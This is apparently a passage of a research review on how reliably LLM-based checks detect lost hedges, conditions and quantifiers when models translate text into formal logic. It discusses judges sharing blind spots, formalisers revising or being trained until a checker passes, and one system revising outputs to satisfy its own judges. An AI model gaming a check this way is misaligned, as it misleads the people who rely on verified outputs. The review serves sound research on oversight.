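Two readers can both notice the word "unlikely" and disagree about what probability it expresses. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 models on 11 such expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They first asked each model to rate each expression from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of human readers.

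They also ran a round trip. They gave a model a numerical probability, asked it for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase represented. The error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials for each model.

An average error of 20 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that ignores its input and always answers "equally likely" gets 50 back every time, which gives an average error of 25. This is a better baseline than the average difference between two random numbers from 0 to 100, which is 33.3 and too easy to beat. Even a perfectly consistent model will make some error, because it gives the same number back for a whole range of inputs. If its answers take k different values, the error is smallest when it divides the scale into k equal intervals and answers with the midpoint of each. A random point in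 an interval of width 100/k is on average a quarter of that width from the midpoint, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k.

| Model | Different values returned (k) | Smallest possible error (25/k) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

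Four of the 19 models, all small, had errors above 25. To check whether these models were guessing, Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's answers among its inputs 5,000 times. About 10% of the shuffles for Mistral 7B had an error as low as its actual answers did, so its results can't be distinguished from chance. GPT-5.4 nano did clearly better than its shuffles, but always answering "equally likely" would have given a lower error.

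A model that gives different numbers for the same phrase returns more values, which raises k and reduces the lower limit of 25/k. The limit therefore makes some inconsistency look like a richer vocabulary, so the actual error is safer to compare.

A low error shows that a model reads probability words the same way it uses them, but not that anyone else reads them that way. On average, the models put "possible" at about 51, while the human average was about 37. A model that describes 51 as "possible" and then reads "possible" as 51 makes no error, yet a typical human reader would be about 14 points away. The test is like a formula round trip with a number in place of the formula, and a model can pass it even if it uses words in a sense that no one else shares.

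The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher probabilities, except for the fixed points "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. They added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for humans. The human averages come from a 1990 review, so some of the difference could reflect changes in how people use the words. "Possible" is a poor target because human readers split between values near 0 and near 50.

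Entailment judges might do worse when hedges appear in context. Petridis and colleagues tested the expressions on their own, but they describe a 2024 study by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they judged the attached statement to be true, an effect much larger than in humans. A checker that already judges "the drug works" to be true could therefore treat "the drug probably works" as almost the same claim, and miss the loss of the hedge.

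Asking for an explanation does not reliably fix the problem. It made most models' answers more stable but increased disagreement between models. For "possible", several of the strongest models became less stable.

### Conditions, exceptions and the scope of hedges

There is less evidence about the other qualifiers. For conditions, the clearest recent results concern whether an argument is valid. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models accepted invalid arguments such as this one: if you want to drive a car, you must have a licence; you don't want to drive a car; so you don't have to have one. The mistake is to read "if" as "only if". A checker that makes this mistake might also pass a formula in which "if any patient reacts badly, the trial stops" has become "the trial stops only if a patient reacts badly". Hasan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Holliday,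 Mandelkern and Zhang in which all 29 models made basic errors with conditionals, "might" and "must". GPT-4, the strongest of them, inconsistently accepted one form of argument with "must" but rejected the same form with "might".

Results on exceptions are more encouraging. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the models that scored over 90% overall mostly handled negation well, and longer arguments were not systematically harder for them. However, versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three of the patterns when given no worked examples. These tests also give the model the relevant premises and have it work out what follows by default, whereas a checker has to notice that an exception has been dropped.

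The closest evidence on whether models notice the scope of a hedge comes from an invalid inference pattern in Hasan and colleagues' benchmark. It tests whether models think "probably both A and B" follows from "probably A" and "probably B". It doesn't, as the lottery showed. On average, the models rejected the inference 52% of the time when the premises were about two people at one event, but only 39% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. Qwen 3 14B rejected it every time with the first wording and 4% of the time with the second. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B were right nearly every time with both, so current models can judge this inference correctly. However, the benchmark marks the scope clearly with "it is probable that", whereas readers have to infer the scope in "every ticket will probably lose".

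Of the losses in the drug argument, only the change in certainty has had much direct testing in recent models. The old NLI results suggest that quantifiers and deleted words are hard for small classifiers, but little evidence shows how often a current model would miss "most" turning into "all", a lost time limit or a deleted "unless". Researchers could easily build a direct test. They could delete one qualifier from each of a set of hedged arguments, mix in an equal number of harmless rewordings, and count the misses for each kind of qualifier and the false alarms on the rewordings.

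## How have these checks performed in tests on formalised text?

The published tests of complete checks use statutes, invented sentences and theorems instead of hedged arguments. They can still show how often a check detects a missing condition or a changed quantifier, and how often it rejects a correct formula.

### Agreement on the Texas statutes

Amrollahi and colleagues ran their formula round trip on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as the translator and once with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 never produced a usable formula for one wildlife rule, so its wildlife results cover 76. When the two formulas disagreed, the model redid the translation it had identified as faulty and every later step, up to three times.

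| Rules | Translator | Formulas agree before repair | Formulas agree after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

Two further runs gave similar totals. The researchers used the NLI classifier described earlier to check whether agreement goes with preserved meaning. Across all the repair experiments, 16.2% of the results that passed the round trip were classified as showing drift, or changed meaning, compared with 28.7% of those that failed. These figures pool 14 sets of results for the same 227 rules, so each rule counts several times and the percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,585 independent results. Before any repair, when each rule counts only once per model, the gap was smaller, with drift in 15.1% of passing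 results (39 of 258) and 24.1% of failing ones (47 of 195).

The same counts show that failing the round trip is only loosely related to drift, which limits its use as a detector. Of the 86 results that the classifier flagged before repair, 47 (55%) had failed the round trip, but so had 148 (40%) of the 367 results that it did not flag.

Part of that relation may come from bad back-translations rather than from the formaliser. A bad back-translation can make the loop fail and also make the classifier flag drift, which alone could produce a gap between passing and failing rules, even if every formula were faithful.

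A bigger problem is that "drift" leaves out the labels "Strengthened" and "Weakened", which a lost qualifier should trigger. Amrollahi and colleagues left them out because neither label separated passing rules from failing ones. "Strengthened" was more common among passing results (21.7%) than failing ones (15.5%), and "Weakened" was about equally common in both groups. If drift included both labels, it would cover 49% of passing results and 54% of failing ones, and most of the gap would disappear. The researchers believe the two labels fail to separate the groups because back-translations are wordy. If so, the classifier cannot distinguish a lost "unless" from a wordy sentence, and the drift figures are no evidence either way about qualifiers.

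One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, also compared 25 rules with the formulas Claude had written, without knowing which had passed.

| Round trip | Faithful | Minor error | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (14 rules) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed (11 rules) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

An error counted as minor if the formula was mostly right but had one detail wrong, such as a bound, a qualifier or a scope. All four errors were minor, as most of the losses in the drug argument would be if they occurred one at a time.

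The error rate was higher among failing formulas (27%) than among passing ones (7%), but in so small a sample this difference could easily be due to chance. If the same four errors were divided at random between the two groups, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 29% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). One error in 14 passing formulas is also compatible with a true error rate as high as about a third. Eight of the 11 failures were false alarms, in which the formula was correct and the loop failed because of a later translation or an ambiguity.

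### Repairing until the check passes

Repair raised the number of traffic rules on which Claude's formulas agreed from 67 to 128. In some of these cases, the original formula, y, passed in the same form in which it had failed, because repairing T3 changes only the second formula, y'. Claude attributed the failure to T3 in 55% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and to T1 in 25%.

This is the right response when y was faithful all along, and the human check suggests that it often was. The drift figures give no sign that repair let through worse formulas. Repair added 120 passing results across the two models and two sets of rules, and the classifier found drift in 18 of them. That is 15%, the same rate as among the results that passed first time. (For GPT-5.2, starting again from the original rule worked slightly better than targeted repair, because of a fault in its diagnoses that the next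 section examines.)

Repair can also make a pass less informative. Zhang and colleagues tested this with compilation, a much weaker check than a round trip, on their 227 textbook statements. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and two language models acting as judges accepted 45 of these as faithful. When GPT-5.2 could read Lean's error messages and revise, 203 translations compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback helped, but the number of translations that compiled and that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76, and the accepted share of those that compiled fell from 83% to 63%.

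Across all versions of the system with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements presumably take more steps, so the extra revision may not be the cause. But a formaliser that revises until a check passes will stop at any formula that passes, and a faithful one may be harder to find than one that has lost a condition.

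### Formulas with one planted change

A more direct test of a check is to give it formulas known to be wrong. Clark and Katz started with correct formulas for English sentences and made one change to each, such as deleting a condition, swapping a quantifier, adding or removing a negation, or reversing an "if...then". They used a solver to confirm that each change altered the formula's meaning.

Two sets of sentences came from ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, benchmarks made of simple computer-generated facts and rules. ProofWriter supplied 4,297 correct formulas and 21,584 altered ones, and PrOntoQA supplied 9,494 correct and 27,255 altered. Clark and Katz generated the third set, with 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered formulas for longer sentences with seven to ten predicates each. A formaliser that loses an "if" or an "unless" deletes a condition, so this test is closer to the problem of lost qualifiers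 than the Texas test.

In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the share of altered formulas that the check rejected (higher is better), and the second is the share of correct formulas it rejected (lower is better).

| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula round trip | 22% / 10% | 16% / 6% | 99% / 99% |
| Direct judge, Qwen2.5 7B | 98% / 20% | 98% / 5% | 50% / 1% |
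| Direct judge, Phi-3.5-mini | 54% / 0% | 42% / 1% | 29% / 1% |
| Direct judge, Mistral 7B | 42% / 3% | 61% / 17% | 5% / 0% |
| Clause-by-clause text comparison, Qwen2.5 7B | 86% / 47% | 98% / 2% | 68% / 41% |
| Two-way NLI on the texts, Qwen2.5 7B back-translations | 81% / 60% | 78% / 30% | 72% / 62% |

The formula round trip performed badly. It rejected only 22.0% of the altered formulas on ProofWriter and 16.0% on PrOntoQA. On the longer sentences, it rejected almost every formula, whether altered (98.8%) or correct (99.1%). The ProofWriter figure is for Qwen alone, and the others are for a majority of the three models.

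We should expect this from a check that doesn't use the original sentence after T1. The models could usually translate a short formula into English and back, but hardly ever a long one, so most short formulas passed and nearly all long ones failed. In both cases the verdict depended mainly on how hard the formula was to translate. The check did slightly better than chance on the short sentences, perhaps because some altered formulas were so odd that the models mistranslated them or tidied them up.

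In the hypothetical batch of 100 formulas from an earlier section, 70 were faithful. At the ProofWriter rates, 63 of those and 23 of the 30 unfaithful ones would pass the check, so a formula that passed would have a 73% chance of being faithful, compared with 70% before the check.

The share of correct formulas that survive the loop is still a useful measure of T2 and T3, and Karia and colleagues (2025) use it that way. Clark and Katz describe an earlier version of their test as repeating the cycle several times and using formal verifiers to check that truth survives. Repetition makes small weaknesses easier to see. If a model preserved meaning in 90% of cycles, and errors in different cycles were independent, only 59% of formulas would survive five cycles. Such a test could help someone choose a reliable back-translator, which would reduce false alarms in a text round trip. But no number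 of cycles can show whether a formaliser left something out of an author's sentence, because the test contains no such sentence.

A direct judge, by contrast, compares the formula with the sentence itself and decides whether they match. Qwen caught 98% of the altered formulas for short sentences but only half for longer ones, where it still accepted nearly every correct formula. The other two judges accepted far too many altered formulas, and Mistral caught only 5% of those for longer sentences. A judge's success on short rules therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do on a paragraph of argument.

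The clause-by-clause comparison is a text round trip in which a model checks that the back-translation contains every clause of the original and nothing new. The model's instructions include a worked example of a rule that has lost one of its two conditions, so it had been told to look for this kind of loss. With Qwen, the comparison did about as well as the direct judge on PrOntoQA, but on ProofWriter it rejected almost half of the correct formulas.

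Two-way NLI did worse, rejecting 60% of correct formulas on ProofWriter. It used the same kind of classifier that produced the drift figures in the Texas study. The error rates do not transfer directly, because the settings differed and Qwen's back-translations may have been poor, but they are another reason not to rely heavily on those drift figures.

### Real errors and broken formulas

Planted errors may differ from the ones that formalisers make, so Clark and Katz also ran the checks on formulas that the three small models had written. For this test they added a fourth benchmark, RuleTaker, which is similar to ProofWriter. They scored each check by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct formulas it accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected. A check that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

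The formula round trip seemed to do better on these formulas, with its best model scoring 86.0% on ProofWriter. But many of the formulas were malformed, including 1,288 of the 3,000 for the longer sentences, and anyone can reject those with a parser. A rule that rejected malformed formulas and accepted everything else beat the best formula round trip on three of the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Formula round trip, best model | Rejecting malformed formulas only |
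|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| RuleTaker | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 72.2% | 58.0% |
| Longer sentences | 58.3% | 77.9% |

A formula that has lost "unless" is still grammatical, so a check's good score on a mixture of ungrammatical and subtly wrong formulas is weak evidence that it catches lost qualifiers. Results on deliberately planted changes are better evidence.

All three models were small and two years old. Newer models would probably be much better direct judges. They would also preserve more formulas through the formula round trip, both correct and altered, so that check would probably not get much better at telling the two apart.

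The sentences are a more serious limitation. The basic range of English that Clark and Katz cover excludes words such as "may" and quantifiers such as "most", and their tables combine all the kinds of planted change. The results suggest that checks can miss a deleted condition, without showing how often, and they don't cover hedges at all. (Their own grammar-based method made no mistakes on the planted changes, and a later section explains how it works and what it leaves out.)

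### Theorems with planted errors

Mohammad and Sheikh planted errors in mathematical theorems. Their benchmark, DriftBench, pairs English statements with Lean versions, many of which they altered by fixed rules. One of their examples uses the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. The correct formula means that there is a point x in the set where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the two quantifiers are swapped, it means only that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

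The researchers adjusted each check so that it wrongly rejected about 3% of the faithful statements. This makes the comparison fair, because any check can catch more errors by rejecting more of everything. (Checking only whether the formula fits Lean's type rules cannot be tuned in this way, and it wrongly rejected 2%.)

| Check | All altered statements caught | Changed quantifiers caught | Missing conditions caught |
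|---|---|---|---|
| Type rules only | 11.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Whether Lean can prove the statement | 41.2% | 46% | 62% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 66% | 61% |
| Direct judge | 63.3% | 74% | 67% |

Back-translation did almost as well as the direct judge, although both missed more than a third of the errors. In the imagined batch of 100 formulas, back-translation at these rates would pass 68 faithful formulas and 12 unfaithful ones, so a formula that passed would have an 85% chance of being faithful, up from 70%. The probe-based method that Mohammad and Sheikh propose, which a later section examines, caught 89.6% of errors.

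The result for provability would not carry over to the premises of an argument. A theorem that has lost a condition is often false, so Lean can't prove it, and the failure reveals the loss. But the formaliser writes an argument's premises down as assumptions, which nobody tries to prove, so the same omission that makes a proof fail in DriftBench would help an argument about Ana to pass.

These figures need some caution. The DriftBench workshop paper contains some errors. Its abstract and text describe 2,183 pairs, but the table listing the benchmark's contents adds up to 2,132. The abstract also gives 41.2% as the type-checking score, but in the results table this is the provability score. Neither error affects the comparison between back-translation and the direct judge, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers closely. The paper also doesn't name the "frontier" model used as the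 direct judge.

### What a rejection means when most formulas are right

How often a checker's rejections are correct depends on the formaliser as well as the checker. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each Lean translation from 0 to 10, and accepted it only if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. In a random sample of translations by another system, Aristotle, a majority of the human reviewers agreed with 44 of the 46 acceptances but with only 4 of the 7 rejections of translations that compiled.

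Rejections were usually right when the formaliser was weaker. Seven systems that translated in a single attempt had 145 rejections in total, and a review classed 132 (91%) as real translation errors. For the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge, the same kind of review found only 4 real errors in 54 rejections (7%), as mentioned in the first section. It attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defective textbook statements, and the remaining 7 to one or both of these causes.

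The reviewers were language models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own work. When Zhang and colleagues tested the review on rejections that humans had already labelled, it missed about one error in six, which is too few to explain the difference between 91% and 7%. Lean also provided evidence that does not depend on any reviewer. It proved that the two translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

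The difference is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a share e of a formaliser's outputs are unfaithful, and that the checker misses a share m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones. Genuine alarms then make up e(1 − m) of all outputs, and false alarms make up (1 − e)f. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

> e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f are both 10%. If 30% of the outputs are unfaithful, the checker correctly flags 27% of all outputs and wrongly flags 7%, so 79% of its alarms are genuine. If 1% of the outputs are unfaithful, only 8% of the same checker's alarms are genuine.

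The same arithmetic applies to round trips and to hedged arguments. As an earlier section described, models asked to paraphrase scientific sentences changed the certainty of at least a third of them. If formalisers lose qualifiers nearly as often, most alarms from a reasonably good checker will be genuine. As formalisers improve, a growing share of the alarms will be false, and a judge who has investigated several false alarms may start ignoring them. The checker may therefore need a lower false-alarm rate to remain useful.

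### When the missing piece is a premise

An entailment check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the translation. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) studied step-by-step arguments written by people, who listed the premises behind each step. The model o3-mini translated each step's conclusion into first-order logic, and a solver then tested whether it followed from the formulas for the listed premises.

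The solver tested 1,305 steps, and 230 failed. When Ansari and Liza gave the solver all the premises of the original problem, the conclusions of 191 of those 230 steps followed. In one case, the writer had concluded that a German politician belonged to two particular assemblies, but had cited only the premise about his memberships and omitted the problem's other premise that he was a German politician.

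Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 failures by hand. They attributed 21 to mistakes in the human reasoning, 11 to o3-mini's translations and 7 to errors in the formulas supplied with the problems. The 11 attributed to translation are about 5% of all 230 failures, but the true share could be higher because they didn't check the remaining 191 individually for translation errors.

This experiment tested whether conclusions follow from premises, the middle link in the chain from original premises to original conclusion, but did not directly test whether formulas match sentences. Ansari and Liza therefore took 50 random conclusions that had passed and compared each with its translation. They found 46 translations faithful, three stronger than the prose and one different in meaning. The faults included an added claim and a quantifier that covered too much. Four errors are too few to establish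 a pattern, but they show that a strengthened formula can pass a valid entailment check.

The supplied formulas were not very reliable either. In 354 of the 763 problems with a definite answer and grammatical formulas, the formalised premises did not support the stated answer. Ansari and Liza excluded these problems from their main experiment. A test that treats human-written formulas as the correct answers may reject a faithful translation because the reference is wrong.

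Hedged arguments are likely to fail entailment checks even more often than these did, because even the author's full premises don't prove the conclusion, as in Ana's case. If a system treats every failed proof as a translation error and sends the formalisation back for revision, one of the easiest ways to pass the check is to delete "unless they are immunocompromised".

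## What if the checker shares the formaliser's blind spots?

The calculations in the previous section gave each checker a single miss rate, whichever formaliser it was checking. This is accurate only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the formaliser's. But people often use the same language model, or two similar ones, for both jobs. The checker and formaliser may then share a blind spot, a kind of error that the checker misses for the same reason the formaliser makes it.

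### How two models come to miss the same loss

In the simplest case, a model misreads the source the same way twice. Suppose an author writes "All the patients did not recover", meaning that some stayed ill. The formaliser takes it to mean that no patient recovered, which is a stronger claim, and writes "for all p, not Recovers(p)". If the same model then judges whether the formula matches the sentence, it will probably misread the sentence the same way and accept the formula. Stateless calls prevent the second call from copying the first, but the model has the same tendencies in both.

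A back-translator can also hide a loss by restoring the author's likely meaning, as in the earlier example where it added "generally" to the drug rule. This can be a sensible guess. Suppose 95% of authors who make a certain kind of medical claim write "most" and 5% write "everyone", and the formaliser turns all the "everyone" claims and a tenth of the "most" claims into "for all". Then 9.5% of all the claims are "most" claims that have become "for all", and 5% are genuine "everyone" claims. If the back-translator renders "for all" as the author's most likely wording, it will write "most" and match the original about two times in three. But "most" misdescribes the formula every time. A text round trip will pass all the "for all" formulas that lost "most" and reject all the faithful ones.

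The fault here is in the back-translation. Replacing the checker would not help, since it correctly reports whether the two sentences match. In three of their four benchmarks, Clark and Katz told the back-translator to describe the formula as written and "do not repair it or add knowledge". They didn't measure how much the instruction helped.

Different models may also have learned the same habits, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text. News reports and press releases in those collections often turn "may help" into "helps", so models from several companies could all treat the two as nearly equivalent. If so, a checker from another company would be less independent than it appears.

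Lastly, developers may train a formaliser to pass the check. The training discourages losses that the checker catches, but rewards formulas with losses it misses as if they were faithful. The remaining losses will increasingly be ones the checker can't detect, even if the two models had nothing in common at the start. Revising a draft until it passes has a similar effect without any training. Xu and colleagues used a separate judge to evaluate their repair system, because the system had revised its outputs to satisfy its own judges.

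### How much a shared blind spot matters

A simple model shows how much these routes could matter. Let the formaliser lose a qualifier in 10% of items, and let the checker miss 20% of ordinary losses. A share s of the losses falls in a common blind spot, and the checker always misses those. The proportion of all items with an undetected loss is then:

> 10% × (s + (1 − s) × 0.2)

This is 2% if there is no shared blind spot (s = 0) and 6% if half of the losses fall in one (s = 0.5).

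Someone who relies on the check sees only the items that pass. If 90% of the faithful items pass, those passing items make up 81% of all items. Faulty items then make up 2/83, or 2.4%, of everything that passes when s = 0, and 6/87, or 6.9%, when s = 0.5.

The table compares running the check once with running it three times and rejecting an item if any run rejects it. The runs are assumed to make independent mistakes, except in the blind spot.

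| Share of losses in the blind spot (s) | Undetected losses, one check | Undetected losses, three checks | Faulty share of passed items, one check | Faulty share of passed items, three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

Without a blind spot, repeating the check catches nearly all the losses that a single check would miss, because an ordinary loss goes undetected only if all three checks miss it (0.2³ = 0.8%). With s = 0.5, repeating the check reduces undetected losses only from 6% to about 5%, and further repeats could not reduce them below 5%.

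Three checks also give more false alarms than one. Only 73% of the faithful items pass all three (0.9³), while every loss in the blind spot still passes. When s = 0.5, the faulty share of the items that pass is therefore slightly higher than after a single check, as the last column shows. If the checker instead rejected the same faithful items each time, the faulty share would fall to 5.9%.

The figures are invented, and the model assumes that each item has at most one loss and that the false-alarm rate does not depend on s. It also assumes that every loss is either certain to escape or has the same 20% chance of escaping, whereas real losses would vary. Treating the repeats as independent is probably the most generous assumption, because a model asked the same question three times will often repeat its answer.

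The model also shows why a test with planted errors can be misleading. If someone deletes qualifiers at random and few of these deletions happen to fall in the blind spot, the test will put the checker's miss rate at about 20%. With s = 0.5, its miss rate on this formaliser's own losses is 60%. Someone who knows both rates can estimate the size of the blind spot. If m is the miss rate on ordinary planted losses and M the miss rate on the formaliser's own, then:

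> s = (M − m) / (1 − m)

Training a formaliser to pass the check raises s. Starting from s = 0.2, 2% of items have a loss in the blind spot and 8% have an ordinary one, so 3.6% have an undetected loss. Suppose training turns a quarter of the ordinary losses into losses the checker can't see and eliminates the rest. The share of items with a loss then falls from 10% to 4%, which looks like success. But the share with an undetected loss rises from 3.6% to 4%, and the checker no longer catches any losses.

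### Do different models make different mistakes?

Engineers make a similar assumption in safety-critical systems, where they sometimes run several programs written by separate teams and take a vote, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran them on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

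The formaliser and the checker may fail on the same sentences because some sentences are hard for both. Suppose half the sentences are easy, and on these the formaliser loses a qualifier 2% of the time and the checker misses 10% of losses. On the hard half, the figures are 18% and 70%. The formaliser's average loss rate is then 10% and the checker's average miss rate is 40%. Multiplying these averages suggests that 4% of sentences have an undetected loss, but the true figure is 6.4%, the average of 0.2% for easy sentences and 12.6% for hard ones. This can happen even if the two models share no training data.

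In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

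The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong where the first is, so it isn't an estimate of s. It still affects how many errors a judge approves. Suppose a judge would itself get wrong half of the questions another model got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of that half, it approves 30% of the model's errors, compared with 17% if it chose among the wrong options at random.

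The agreement may be less worrying than it looks, for two reasons. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated students would agree more than a third of the time. Some questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct. Accurate models would agree on those because they chose the right answer, which could explain some of their extra agreement.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it approved wrong answers that it would have given too. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions that it got wrong. Something similar could explain why GPT-5.2, as described earlier, wrongly rejected so many translations by newer models.

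Similarity between two models can affect a judge's scores even when the models come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of the similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they would be expected to give the same answer 82% of the time (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they actually agree 91% of the time, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5.

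Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since better models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

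Goel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Liu and others and by Panickssery and others, which found that models favour their own outputs. Some leaderboards therefore don't let a judge rate itself, but the results for similar models suggest that this isn't enough. A judge that considers "Ana recovers" an adequate version of "Ana will probably recover" may accept that formalisation from any model, even if it doesn't recognise or prefer the model's style.

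Both research groups found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, and if the trend has continued, current models will share more errors. But most of the questions tested knowledge and problem-solving, and none tested whether a formula preserves a hedge, so models that make similar mistakes on those questions could still treat a word like "probably" differently.

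### Shared misses in tests on formalised text

Some evidence comes from formalisation itself. On every benchmark that included both tests, each of the three judges that Clark and Katz tested had lower balanced accuracy on translations that the same models had written than on planted changes. On PrOntoQA, for example, Qwen's balanced accuracy fell from 96.5% to 73.4%.

The published scores imply that Qwen missed about 32% of the incorrect translations there, compared with less than 2% of the planted errors. About 16% of the incorrect translations were malformed, and the scores don't show how many of those Qwen accepted. Depending on that number, Qwen missed between 19% and 38% of the well-formed ones. The formula for s would then put between 18% and 37% of the well-formed ones in the blind spot.

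That estimate is probably too high. Some translations may have counted as incorrect only because a predicate had an unexpected name, and Qwen could reasonably accept those. The results also combine translations by all three models, so they don't show whether Qwen was particularly lenient towards its own. They do suggest that a judge can do much better on planted errors than on real ones.

Clark and Katz also took a majority vote of the three judges on the planted changes. The table compares that vote with the best single judge and with the result we would expect if the judges' mistakes were independent.

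| Altered formulas rejected | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | 97.8% | 98.4% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three | 61.1% | 64.9% | 26.8% |
| Majority, if mistakes were independent | 72% | 76% | 17% |

On the longer sentences, the majority vote rejected barely half as many altered formulas as Qwen alone. This was mainly because the other two judges were weak, not because of a shared blind spot. Phi and Mistral accepted so many altered formulas that they often outvoted Qwen when it was right. Overlap between the judges helped the vote, because a majority needs two judges to reject the same formula, and judges that seldom reject anything will do this more often if their rejections overlap.

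On the short sentences, the judges' shared misses made the vote worse. Qwen rejected almost every altered formula, so the majority usually missed one only when Phi and Mistral both did. Those two tended to miss the same formulas, so the majority rejected about 11 percentage points fewer altered formulas than independent judges would have. Voting did reduce false alarms. On ProofWriter, the majority rejected under 1% of the correct formulas, while Qwen alone rejected 20%.

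The number of altered formulas that all three judges accepted is a clearer sign of a shared blind spot. If no judge abstained, the published rates imply that all three accepted the altered formula for 43% to 48% of the longer sentences, compared with 34% if their mistakes were independent. So even a system that rejected a formula whenever any judge objected would catch only 52% to 57% of the errors. Adding two judges from other model families would catch 2 to 8 percentage points more of the errors than using Qwen alone.

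Asking a checker a different question is another way to seek independence between checks. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to check whether each formal statement matched its source sentence, and separately whether every claim in the source appeared in the formal version. The second check missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the first had missed. If the first check misses 20% of errors, for example, both miss 18.4% (92% of 20%), so the second catches few additional errors.

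But the 92% doesn't prove that the two checks share a blind spot. The second check looks only for claims that are entirely missing, so it may also miss most of the errors the first check catches. It would probably miss a dropped hedge, because "Ana recovers" still represents the claim that Ana will probably recover, though incorrectly.

Xu and colleagues also describe a missed error that could easily occur in a hedged argument. While repairing a proof about everyday sentences, the formaliser added a premise that wasn't in the source, that someone was human. The judge that compared statements with their sources did not flag it. The researchers note that this judge can miss an added premise if common sense makes it plausible. In Ana's case, the premise that she is not immunocompromised would complete the proof. The author wrote "unless they are immunocompromised" because some patients are,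 but a formaliser might still add the premise, and a judge might accept it, because it is true of most patients.

### Does it help to replace the diagnoser?

An experiment in the Texas study looks like direct evidence that a second model helps. After a failed round trip, GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing which of its own translations to repair. It identified T1, the original formalisation, as the faulty one in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Amrollahi and colleagues then had Claude make the diagnoses, while GPT-5.2 still did all the translations and repairs.

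| Diagnoser of GPT-5.2's translations | Traffic: formulas agree after repair | Wildlife: formulas agree after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 94.7% |

Repairs also became cheaper. On the wildlife rules, the number of model calls per repair fell from about 26 to 6.

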